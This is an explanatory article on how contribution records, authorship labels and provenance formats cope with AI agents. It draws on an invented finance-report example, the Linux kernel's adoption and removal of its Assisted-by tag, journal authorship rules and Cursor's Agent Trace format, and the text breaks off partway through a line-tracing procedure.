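# Recording who contributed what when AI agents and people work together

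## What is a contribution record, and why do AI agents make it harder to keep?

A contribution record is an account of who did what in making a shared piece of work. It can be as short as a newspaper by-line or as long as the edit history of a Wikipedia page. Many scientific papers end with one that lists which author designed the study and which ran the statistics. The *work product* is the shared result, such as a report, a dataset or a change to a program. A *contribution* is any identifiable part in making it: writing, editing, researching, checking, instructing or approving.

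Much of the record is never formally written down. In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for an academic workshop on the subject, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) point out that people who work together keep an informal tally of who contributed what in memory, conversation and old drafts. That tally depends on colleagues having seen one another work. When AI agents do the work between meetings, nobody has seen it, so the written record has to cover more than before.

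### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions such as searching, running code, editing files and sending messages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on the exact definition. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, emphasizes that agents make decisions and act with limited human supervision.

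Agents often work in groups. The AI company Anthropic recommends one arrangement as the starting point for most uses, described in its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). An *orchestrator* receives the task, plans it, does some of it directly and hands bounded parts to *subagents*. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), returns a condensed result and then terminates. The orchestrator combines the results. This makes contributions harder to record because the orchestrator receives only a summary of each subagent's work, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. The subagent also no longer exists by the time anyone has a question about its work.

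### Ana's quarterly report

In this invented example, Ana works in a company's finance department and owes her colleagues the quarterly report. She asks her orchestrator to have a draft finished by Monday, mentioning that she is on sick leave until then. The orchestrator starts a research subagent, which gathers the figures from the company's shared folders, and then a drafting subagent, which writes the text. The draft goes to Ben for review, and his own review agent approves it through his account. On Monday Ana publishes the report, which gives the quarter's revenue as 4.2 million euros instead of the correct 2.4 million.

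Somebody at the company now wants to know what happened. The research subagent may have read the wrong table, or the drafting subagent may have swapped two digits. Ben may have studied the report closely or never opened it. Anyone who reads Ana's prompt to investigate will also learn that she was ill, which has nothing to do with the revenue.

Real systems come close to this. IMDA describes an application at PwC Singapore in which three coordinated agents, working mostly in sequence, draft sections of internal reports. PwC divides human responsibility for the application among several groups, including the use case's owner, a technology risk team and the unit that built it.

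### Five questions about one wrong number

For the revenue figure, "Who did this?" is at least five questions, and they have different answers once agents do the work.

| Question | Ana writes the report and Ben reads it | Agents write and review it |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the part? | Ana | The research subagent or the drafting subagent |
| Who instructed it? | Ana's manager in outline, Ana in detail | Ana in outline, the orchestrator in detail |
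| Who authorised it? | The company, through Ana's job and her access to the folders | The company gave Ana access, and she passed it on to her agents |
| Who decided to accept it? | Ben, then Ana | Ben or his review agent, then Ana |
| Who answers for it? | Ana, and behind her the company | Ana, Ben or the company, depending on rules that may not exist yet |

Instruction and authorisation are easy to confuse. An instruction sets a task, while an authorisation gives permission to carry it out. Suppose the orchestrator told the research subagent to find the revenue figures, and the access passed down from Ana also covered the payroll folder. The subagent then had permission to open payroll files, although nobody had asked it to. An agent can also receive a task that it has no permission to perform. The *delegation chain* is the path along which permission passed, from the company to Ana to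 the orchestrator to the subagent.

Accepting a piece of work also differs from registering an approval, which is an event in a computer system. Ben or his agent may have made the decision behind the approval, or nobody may have considered the matter at all. In *Where Accountability Lives*, a study of the documentation and contract terms for four coding agents, Farrag and Saber (2026) explain that an approval records that a party with authority performed an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. Evidence of who actually decided is called a *decision record*, and most systems do not keep one.

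The last question differs from the others because a company can answer it without looking at any log, by naming a *responsible person*. This is the human who answers for an agent's contribution, whether or not that human wrote or read it. *Explicit provenance*, a detailed trace of each step, can support an estimate of how much each party contributed to an outcome. But as *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes clear, that estimate does not by itself establish who bears responsibility.

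Farrag and Saber divide the problem differently. For every event in a software project, they ask who had authority, who executed it, who had to verify it, who bears the consequences and what record remains. They don't ask separately who gave the instructions, because they treat the assignment of a task as one of nine events. Work with subagents deserves that separate question, because the orchestrator writes most of the detailed instructions and quite possibly no person ever reads them.

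### Attribution, provenance, logs, authorship and accountability

Five further words circulate in this field, and writers often use one where they mean another.

*Attribution* is a statement that links a contribution to whoever made it, such as "the drafting subagent wrote the second paragraph". A *provenance record* is broader. It covers the inputs, the steps and who carried them out. The standard vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium recommends for exchanging such records. In that model, an "agent" is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so Ana, her employer and her software are all agents. A provenance record is always somebody's account. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the model, two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both count as valid.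 If Ana's orchestrator writes the provenance record for its own run, the company has the orchestrator's account of that run.

An *audit log* records events in the order they happened, so that someone can check them later. It includes events that don't appear in the finished work, such as a failed search or a refused request for access. A provenance record usually starts from the finished work and traces its history backward.

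*Authorship* is a claim to the substance of a work and to the credit for it. Imteyaz and colleagues distinguish it from procedural ownership, which a worker gains by prompting an AI and reviewing and accepting its output. Ana has procedural ownership of the quarterly report, but she may not be able to defend its account of the quarter to a sceptical board, and she may not know which parts of it are hers. The workshop proposal cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often failed to remember the source of material they had made with AI, especially when they had done some steps themselves and AI had done others.

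*Accountability* is a relation between people. In the definition that Farrag and Saber take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A record can serve as evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it. Ye (2026) shows why in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, with an example from peer review. One reviewer takes a criticism from a language model, checks it against the paper and could defend it. Another pastes in the same criticism without understanding it, which Ye calls "unowned judgment". A trace of where the words came from would look the same for both.

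Imteyaz and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about what better records can achieve. They designed an exercise in which groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every agent interaction. The groups have to work out who had the idea for the central framing, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting and who should answer if the main claim is wrong. The organisers predict that the log will give no definitive answers. Since they wrote both the materials and the prediction, the exercise illustrates their distinction but does not measure how often logs fail. The questions are also unusually hard. Ana's company wants to know where 2.4 turned into 4.2, and a log with the full text of each handoff could well settle that, though someone would still have to read it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports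 that interaction logs can preserve individual contributions. Automatic methods, however, still have difficulty identifying which agent caused an error and at which step.

### Commits, pull requests and the name in the author field

Programmers keep the most detailed everyday contribution records, and much of the evidence on agents comes from their work. Most of them use Git, a program that tracks the versions of a set of files. A *commit* is a saved version with a date, a message and two name fields. According to Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, the *author* is the person who originally wrote the work and the *committer* is the person who last applied it, so a volunteer who sends in a correction and the project member who adds it both get credit. Git copies these names from settings on the user's computer and does not check them.

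On hosting sites such as GitHub, a *pull request* is a proposal to bring a set of commits into the main version. Colleagues comment on it, a reviewer may register an *approval*, and someone then merges the change. Suppose Ana's company uses pull requests for its reports. The orchestrator commits the draft and opens the pull request through Ana's account, Ben's agent approves it through Ben's account, and Ana merges it. The history will show a report by Ana with an approval from Ben, just as it would if they had done everything by hand.

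For a long time that was good enough, because whoever typed the text had normally understood the request, had a login issued by an employer, and would be around the following week to explain the work. A reader could usually guess the answers to all five questions correctly from the one name in the author field. Even then, the name could leave out something important. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page about a university department. Which student did it may not matter, but it may matter a good deal that the department told the student to. Simple bots also made authorship less clear, because a bot's contribution on GitHub takes the same form as a person's. Farrag and Saber cite a survey that found bots in 93 of 351 popular GitHub projects.

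AI agents make it harder to tell who contributed what. They split work among processes that leave no name, and they act through people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), drawing on experience at a start-up, notes that a GitHub approval stores only an account, a revision, a state and a time. Giving each agent its own name would help, but login systems are typically designed for a single, unique individual, and IMDA reports that they work poorly when an agent acts for several people or starts subagents.

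Humans also don't always choose who does the work. Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post on liability law, considers orchestrators that call on agents from other companies while a task is running. No human chose that combination of agents, and the handoffs between them are typically opaque and unlogged. Srinivasan is making a legal argument and gives no figures for how often this happens. Ana's case is milder, since one company controls all the agents and could log every handoff. But even complete logs would not record Ben's state of mind when his agent approved the draft.

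### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

Several technical devices make records harder to falsify. One is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. Even the slightest change to the data gives a completely different string. Git uses hashes as keys for storing content. *Secrets Revealed*, a tutorial chapter on Git's internals, shows that a file containing only the word "sweet" and a line break always gets a key beginning aa823728, whatever the file's name. If Ben's approval refers to the hash of a particular version, anyone can check whether Ana published that version or a later one.

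For this to work, two different files must not share a hash. Git has traditionally used the SHA-1 hash function, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. *The Git Object Model* therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls finding such a pair "virtually impossible". No such pair is known for newer functions such as SHA-256.

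A *hash chain* extends the protection to a whole history. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter even the date of an old commit without changing every commit that follows, as the programmer Ciro Santilli observes. A person with full control of the history can still rewrite all of it, and the change is detectable only if somebody else has kept a copy of a later hash to compare.

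A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a key. Ben's computer keeps a private key, which he should share with no one, and he publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the report's hash to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the report has not changed since. If Ben's agent can use the private key, its signatures are as valid as his. Farrag and Saber make the same point about the main tools for signing steps in software production, which show that a named identity ran a step but not that a person reviewed the change.

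An *access token* is a string that a program presents to a service in place of a password. Booth and colleagues expect agents to rely on OAuth, the most common standard for issuing tokens. A token can limit its holder to certain actions for a certain time, and IMDA recommends such limits for agents, along with a clear record of every delegation. But many tokens work for whoever holds them. If the orchestrator passes Ana's token to the research subagent, the file server will log the subagent's access as Ana's, even though she was ill in bed at the time.

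## What should the label on a shared work say?

A label is the part of a contribution record that stays attached to the work, such as a by-line, an acknowledgement or a line at the end of a commit message. It has room for only a few words, so its designer has to decide which of the five questions about a contribution matters most. Linux developers argued over that decision on their public mailing list from July 2025 to October 2026. They adopted a label for AI help, shortened it and then dropped it, and the reasons people gave are still in the list's archive.

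### Signed-off-by for people, Assisted-by for tools

Linux is the *kernel*, or core program, of the operating systems on most web servers and on Android phones. Its developers usually submit changes by email rather than by pull request. A contributor sends a *patch*, which is a commit written out as text, to a mailing list and to the *maintainers* who look after that part of the kernel. Related patches go out as a series, introduced by a *cover letter*. Once a maintainer accepts a patch, its commit message (which kernel developers also call the changelog) becomes part of the permanent Git history, but the cover letter usually remains only in the list's archive.

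Commit messages end in *trailers*, machine-readable lines that mostly name people and their roles. Signed-off-by is the trailer that carries legal weight. A person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they wrote the contribution or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Maintainers add their own sign-offs as they pass a patch along, so the trailers also show who handled it.

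In July 2025 the developers David Alan Gilbert and Sasha Levin each proposed a trailer for AI tools, Gilbert's in a patch titled *Tool disclosure tag*. Levin first tried Co-developed-by, the kernel's existing trailer for joint authors. It fitted badly because kernel rules require each co-developer's sign-off directly after it, and a sign-off is a certification, which a program cannot make. The news site LWN reported that Konstantin Ryabitsev objected to any trailer and wanted the information in the cover letter. The project adopted that view more than a year later.

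The maintainers discussed the question at their annual Summit in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this agreement but did not promise enforcement.

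The resulting text, Levin's *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* (2025), contains one flat prohibition: "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." The human who submits the patch has to review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. For the tool there was a new trailer, with this as the example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

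The line gives the agent, the version of its model and, optionally, any specialised analysis tools, such as Coccinelle and sparse, which are older programs for transforming and checking code. Contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as editors and compilers. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, said he would apply the patch if nobody objected. Nobody did, and the text shipped with Linux 7.0.

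The Signed-off-by trailer identifies a responsible person. The Assisted-by trailer partly shows who produced the patch, and the rule's stated purpose was to track AI's changing role in kernel development. Neither trailer shows what the person asked the agent to do.

The script that contributors run on their patches did not recognise the new line until Levin's *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* updated it in March 2026. Corbet then mentioned the rule in the main guide for contributors, in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, hoping that a few more of them would see it.

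Blake (2026), a developer who wanted a stronger label, described in *Documentation: coding-assistants: add optional Acted-By: trailer* a trailer with a digital signature over the hash of the whole source tree. Blake withdrew it in April after Ryabitsev pointed out that the rest of the kernel has usually changed by the time a maintainer applies an emailed patch, so the tree has a different hash and the signature no longer matches.

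### Why the model's name disappeared

In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (1 July 2026), Christian Brauner complained that the kernel's history had begun to serve as free advertising for AI companies. He saw no benefit in knowing which model had been used. He preferred to stop requiring disclosure altogether because, in his experience, few people outside the core contributors bothered with it. As a compromise, he suggested a tag reading only "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

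Corbet replied the same day with two reasons he remembered for recording the model. The project could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security fault. He would not guess whether either use would arise. He also counted the tags in the first test release of Linux 7.2 and found 706, about 5% of commits. He thought a rule that everybody ignored was worse than none, so the project should either enforce this one or drop it.

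Others had practical objections to naming models. Theodore Ts'o told Mauro Carvalho Chehab that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. He added that the program around the model, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, was also starting to matter. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, knew of companies that refuse to let their model's name appear.

Corbet posted the simplified rule for comment on 22 July and admitted he was nervous because he did not think it was his role to set such policy. In his message, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, he also disclosed that at least one maintainer was already deleting Assisted-by tags before applying patches. Ryabitsev responded with a variant he had been trying, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which omits the product name and lists what the LLM did. He found it easy to teach an agent to write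 this line. The project adopted the plain version, and the tag described in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* then included only "LLM" and any analysis tools.

After that change, the tag could no longer serve either purpose Corbet had remembered. This was probably a small loss, because a search for one model's commits would have missed those from contributors who never used the tag.

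### What reviewers wanted the tag for

Jeff Layton went further and proposed deleting the requirement, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. He had no strong preference about the outcome and mainly wanted to know the purpose, because that would determine what to collect and in what form.

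Kroah-Hartman's answer was to get people to follow the rule. In a message that Jori Koolstra quotes, he said he didn't care if contributors made up a name, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. Koolstra had started the argument by following the documentation and adding a model name to some clean-up commits. In a follow-up, Kroah-Hartman explained that he needed to know whether to evaluate a patch differently from one a person had made alone, and that he had no interest in statistics.

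Laurent Pinchart used the information in much the same way, to choose how to review a patch and how soon. He did not need a tag for that, since any form a human could read when the patch arrived would do. Layton concluded that the information belonged in the cover letter, where there is room for detail and it does not clutter the permanent history. Lorenzo Stoakes disagreed, because a reviewer can spot a standard tag immediately and search for it, which is harder with "vague paragraphs".

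I would put the difference in terms of time.

A reviewer needs the information once, when the patch arrives, so a cover letter is enough. Someone investigating a fault two years later starts from the Git history, where the tag is still attached to the commit, but they have to search for the cover letter separately.

### How much help needs a label?

Boris Burkov suspected that people disagreed about the tag's value partly because they had different kinds of help in mind. Burkov's message listed seven kinds, from a patch that an LLM wrote in one go to a useful AI summary at the top of a Google search. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool created a meaningful amount of the content, and they exempt trivial help such as spelling fixes, code completion and reformatting.

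| What the LLM did | Burkov's view | Kernel guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the patch in one go | Tag | Disclose, and include the prompt |
| Wrote the patch, and a person carefully reviewed every line | Tag | Disclose |
| Explored possible designs, and a person wrote the patch | No tag so far | No specific rule |
| Helped to debug or reproduce a fault, and a person wrote the fix | No tag so far | Name the tool in the changelog if it found the problem |
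| Reviewed a person's patch | No tag so far | No specific rule |
| Helped a person to research some existing code | No tag | No specific rule |
| Summarised search results | No tag | No specific rule |

Burkov stopped after the second row, reasoning that tagging the next three would cover practically every patch and make the distinction meaningless. The guidelines draw the line differently in some cases. Under the guidelines, a changelog that a tool translated from another language counts, and contributors who are in doubt should choose transparency.

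Another proposal kept the tag and added a comment on how much the AI had helped. The examples, which Brauner quotes in his reply, ran from translating the commit message to the joking "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A contributor who understands that little is the least likely to say so. Brauner preferred to let each subsystem require whatever detail its maintainers could use, with no kernel-wide rule.

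Carvalho Chehab doubted that any threshold made sense. He saw no difference between crediting an LLM and crediting a compiler or a favourite search engine, and cared only whether the patch met his criteria. He wanted to forbid sending an AI's output unedited, with an exception for things like typo fixes.

### Why nobody could enforce it

Vlastimil Babka, in an exchange with Pinchart and Stoakes, argued that disclosure of LLM use was impossible to enforce. A contributor can deny having used an LLM, and a maintainer has no definite proof, however obvious the signs are. Babka thought this had probably already happened among memory management developers. If tagged patches then get a harsher review, the rule penalises honesty, and people stop disclosing.

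Pinchart replied that concealment can also hurt contributors. Kernel development depends largely on trust, and maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them are likely to hold every later patch to a higher standard. He hoped that most people who knew the rule would follow it even if it put them at some disadvantage, but acknowledged that this might be naive.

Each of them is right about a different group. People have a reason to hide AI use when the extra scrutiny would hurt them more than the loss of trust if they were caught, weighted by the chance of being caught. A developer with ten years' standing has a lot of trust to lose, but a stranger sending a single patch has almost none, so the tag would be most reliable from the people reviewers least need to worry about. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over it, had made this point more bluntly in January.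 Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that he told Stoakes documentation would never stop low-quality AI patches, because the people who send them do not label them.

Carvalho Chehab suggested having Sashiko, the project's AI review tool, detect such patches and attach a warning. He expected this to be more reliable than asking people to tag their own patches, but offered no test of it. Babka's problem would also remain, because the warning would be a guess that the contributor could still deny.

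### The requirement ends

In September 2026 Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large test release of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag, Assisted-by, that could show whether AI was responsible. LWN counted the tagged commits from the start of the cycle up to the seventh release candidate. Of 18,533 non-merge commits, 1,884 had the tag, or about 10%. That was twice the share Corbet had found in July, but still far below what anyone believed the true figure to be.

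A missing tag may tell a reviewer little about whether AI helped with a commit. Suppose that AI helped with a share *p* of all commits and that contributors used the tag only when AI had helped. With 10% of commits tagged, the chance that an untagged commit had AI help is (*p* − 0.10) / 0.90. If AI helped with half of all commits, a missing tag lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 50% to 44%. If it helped with nine in ten, the estimate falls from 90% to 89%. A tag that was present was still informative, which gives some support to a point Stoakes had made in July, in a message that Pinchart quotes, that every rule gets broken sometimes and that this does not make the rules worthless.

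About 30 invited developers discussed the tag at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans, drawing on LWN's report, describes the argument. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit it and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage people from using the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a Not-assisted-by tag, and Arnd Bergmann said one would help him decide whom to spend time helping. The developers agreed to drop the requirement, and the next day Levin, who had written the original rule, posted the patch to remove it.

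Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart still disagreed, arguing that the project needed to set clear expectations about AI even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds answered on 13 October that Pinchart might as well give up compilers and write in assembler, and that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against using tools. He expected contributors to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

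That reply is a stronger argument against a ban than against disclosure, and Pinchart had asked for disclosure. The compiler comparison still gives some support to the case against disclosure, because nobody has to declare a compiler. But a compiler translates code that a programmer has already written, while an LLM can supply code that the person submitting it has never understood. Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart had wanted to know about that case in July.

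Linux kernel developers removed the attribution requirement between 16 and 26 October 2026. On 16 October, Linuxiac cautioned that the change was still only a proposal. On 26 October, Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* ("Linux will stop asking whether AI wrote the code"), reported that developers had taken the requirement out of both the documentation and the checking script, and linked to the commit in Torvalds's repository. By November the published kernel documentation had no attribution section, but it still banned agents from adding Signed-off-by and held the submitter fully responsible.

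### What the cover letter should contain

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. The kernel guidelines, which the removal left unchanged, suggest that contributors state which tools they used, which portions the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts. For a longer session, they can include a summary instead. Attendees at the Summit preferred to have this information in the cover letter, though the guidelines still mention changelogs too. Maintainers may treat a tool-assisted patch like any other, ask for more testing, give it a lower priority or reject it outright.

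This is much more than the tag ever recorded. Torvalds soon provided an example with ten of his own patches, meant to speed up cases where many processors read the same file. According to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he said that Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. An "Assisted-by: LLM" tag would have given reviewers almost none of this detail. They then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, and Torvalds handed further development to another developer.

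Prose is harder to search than a one-line tag and easier to skip. People who ignored the tag may well ignore a request for a paragraph, and nobody has yet published a count of how many cover letters include one.

### Co-authored-by and project-wide notices

Many projects outside the kernel use Co-authored-by, a trailer that gives a name and an email address. GitHub displays the co-author beside the main author. Programmers used it to credit colleagues who had worked on a commit together, and some coding agents, including Claude Code, have added themselves by default. These trailers are easy to count, but they imply more than Assisted-by does, because a co-author can normally explain the work and share the blame for it, and an agent that has terminated can do neither. The trailer also looks the same whether the agent wrote one function or the entire change, and agents add such markers inconsistently.

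A project can instead disclose AI use once, in its documentation, with a notice such as "AI agents write much of this code, and a named maintainer reviews every change". This avoids repeating the same trailer in thousands of commits, and the notice can describe the review process, which no trailer does. However, it gives no information about any particular commit, and it goes out of date when practice changes. Formats such as Agent Trace, by contrast, record AI's part down to individual lines.

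### Authors, contributors and tools in research

Scientific journals settled whether AI can be an author much faster than the kernel developers agreed on their tag. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. Since 2023 the committee has held that chatbots cannot be authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A model could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it cannot be accountable for the work, which is also why the kernel developers do not let agents add a Signed-off-by tag.

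The ICMJE wants authors to disclose AI help in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and help with data, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. Editors therefore have the information when they need it and readers can still find it later, so journals don't have to choose between serving the reviewer and serving a later investigator, the choice Layton and Stoakes disagreed about.

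The large publishers have similar rules but differ on what must be disclosed. Springer Nature does not accept language models as authors, and exempts AI-assisted copy editing from disclosure. Elsevier asks authors to state which tool they used and why, and to confirm that they reviewed the output and take responsibility. *Science* has also asked for the full prompts. These rules depend on self-reporting, as the kernel's did, and an editor who suspects undisclosed chatbot use has no better proof than Babka had.

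At least one venue has tried the reverse. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in 2025, required every paper to list an AI system as first author and used AI reviewers. Its submission form asked the humans involved to grade the AI's part in the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. This was a useful experiment in openness, since authors had no reason to hide AI involvement that the conference required. However, the people still had to answer for any mistakes, even with an AI listed first.

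Authorship is a crude label even among humans, because the tenth name on a paper may belong to the person who did all the statistics. CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, divides contributions into 14 roles, including conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, software, supervision, validation, and writing the original draft. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. The roles describe what people did, but the journal still decides who counts as an author.

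That separation suits agents fairly well. A paper could state that an agent did part of the formal analysis without calling it an author. But CRediT has no role for giving detailed instructions to an agent or for deciding to accept its output. "Supervision" comes closest, but readers will picture a professor supervising a doctoral student, whom the professor can question for years afterwards.

### Copyright and the cost of not knowing

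Labels can also affect who owns a work. The US Copyright Office does not treat purely AI-generated material as having a human author. People who register a work that includes such material may claim their own contributions. The office's guidance, quoted in the blog LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), tells them to describe what the human made and what the AI generated, but only when the AI-generated part is more than trivial.

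Decades of human-written code in the Linux kernel remain under copyright whatever happened to the tag in October, so LPAR goes too far in arguing that nobody can claim US copyright in the kernel without it. Its argument is that nobody can tell which parts are AI-generated without the tag, and that without copyright the kernel's licence, the GPL, would be unenforceable and companies could take the code private. The tag would not have met the office's requirement anyway, since it showed only that an LLM had helped with a commit, not which lines it wrote. The kernel guidelines still include a question about which portions a tool affected, which comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

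A sounder worry is that if someone has to separate human from AI-generated code in ten years, the evidence will be scattered through old emails, if it exists at all. Brauner, by contrast, thought that disclosure itself brought an undefined legal status into the kernel's history, so a careful contributor might be creating evidence against the project's own copyright.

### When the shares cannot be separated

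All these labels depend on there being a fact about who contributed what. According to the argument from *contribution dissolution*, close collaboration leaves no such fact. Suppose Ana writes a paragraph, an agent rewrites it, she restores one sentence and changes its emphasis, and the agent adjusts the rest to match. After six rounds, no part of the paragraph belongs to either of them alone. Counting words does not help, because the agent may have typed a sentence whose point was entirely Ana's.

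A more basic problem with percentages is that a figure like "60% AI" depends on the method chosen to divide the work, even though it looks like a measurement. If the paragraph would not exist without Ana and would not exist without the agent, then each was necessary for all of it, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. Economists have long known the same problem in teams of workers, as when two people lift a load that neither could move alone.

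A label can list acts instead of shares of the work. Even when the contributions are thoroughly blended in the text, it may be clear that Ana supplied the sales figures, the agent proposed the order of the sections, and Ana read the final version on Monday morning. Each of these acts happened at a particular time, and someone could have recorded it. Ryabitsev's list of design, code and tests follows this principle, as does CRediT.

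The reply works well for errors and responsibility, because the wrong revenue figure can be traced regardless of who wrote the prose around it. Credit for ideas is harder to assign. Ana may have thought of the report's main theme while reading a draft by the agent, which was responding to a remark of hers. A log could show the order of those events without showing whose idea the theme was, and crediting it to one of them on the label would go beyond what anybody knows.

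### Three labels for Ana's report

In the kernel's original style, the commit containing the quarterly report would end like this, with an invented agent and model:

```
Assisted-by: ReportAgent:model-7
Signed-off-by: Ana
```

Ana would have to add the second line herself on Monday, since an agent may not sign for her. The label names a responsible person. It also lets the company find other reports from the same model, in case that model often misreads tables. The shorter "Assisted-by: LLM" would not make that possible. Neither version shows that there were two subagents, or that Ben's account approved the draft.

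A list of roles on the pattern of CRediT gives more detail:

> Conceptualization and supervision: Ana. Data curation: research subagent. Writing, original draft: drafting subagent. Validation: Ben.

Now the company knows there are two places to look for the wrong figure. But the orchestrator is missing, because no role fits an agent that divides up a task and writes instructions for others. "Supervision" overstates the part played by someone who was ill in bed. And the entry for Ben may be false, since the approval came from his review agent.

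A short statement in the manner of a cover letter avoids that mistake:

> AI agents gathered the figures from the company's shared folders and drafted the text. An AI review agent approved the draft through Ben's account. Ana published the report and is responsible for its contents.

The label leaves out which agent handled the revenue figure and whether Ben or Ana compared that figure with the source table. A sentence about that comparison would have been the most useful part of any of the three labels, because a colleague who read "nobody has checked the figures" would have known to check them. The kernel documentation similarly requires AI assistants that fix bugs to state explicitly what they could not build or test.

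Ana could also follow the kernel guidelines exactly and include her prompt, since one short prompt produced most of the report. But every reader would then learn from the prompt that she had been on sick leave.

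## Which agent produced which part?

None of the three labels on Ana's report shows which agent wrote the line with the wrong revenue figure. Software can record that while the agents are writing. Without such a record, an auditor can sometimes work it out from the finished text, but only if the agents hid a signal in the wording when they wrote it. A company can also rerun its agents without one of them and see how much worse the reports get. This measures how much that agent matters to the reports rather than which parts it wrote, since an agent can matter a lot without writing any of the text.

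### What an Agent Trace record contains

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, sets out a common format for recording which lines of a file came from AI. Version 0.1.0 appeared in January 2026 as a request for comments. Cursor designed it for program code, but it would work for any text file in Git. If Ana's company kept its reports that way, the record for her draft might look like this, with invented values:

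```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "(unique identifier)",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-11T21:40:00Z",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "(hash of Sunday's commit)"},
  "tool": {"name": "report-agent", "version": "3.1"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "reports/third-quarter.md",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the drafting session)",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-7"},
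      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 5,
        "end_line": 30,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5b1c90e2"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The first three fields give the version of the format, an identifier for the record and the time. (The schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so a strict validator would reject the specification's complete examples, which use 0.1.0.) The `vcs` (version control system) field holds the hash of the commit, and `tool` names the program that made the record.

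Each file under `files` has a list of conversations, which are the sessions in which an agent did the work. Each conversation's `url` links to the transcript, which in Ana's case might also contain her remark about being ill.

The `contributor` has a type and, for AI, a model identifier that combines the provider's name with the model's. The type can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The `mixed` type covers AI text that a person has edited and human text that an AI has edited. It isn't divided further, so an AI paragraph that Ana rewrote would get the same label as one where she only added a comma.

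Each entry in `ranges` gives the first and last line numbers of a passage in that commit. The optional `content_hash` is a hash of the passage, which lets software recognise the passage after someone has moved it, provided the wording is unchanged. The specification's examples use murmur3, a fast hash function that does not protect against deliberate forgery, so a matching hash cannot prove that nobody has tampered with the passage.

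### From a line to its record

Suppose the revenue figure was on line 12 in Sunday's commit. On Monday Ana inserts two lines above it, which moves it to line 14. An investigator could then trace it like this:

1. Run Git's blame command on line 14. It returns the commit that last changed the line, which is Sunday's, and the line's position in that commit, which was 12.
2. Look up the trace record for Sunday's commit and this file.
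3. Find the range that contains line 12. Here it is lines 5 to 30, which model-7 wrote in the drafting session.

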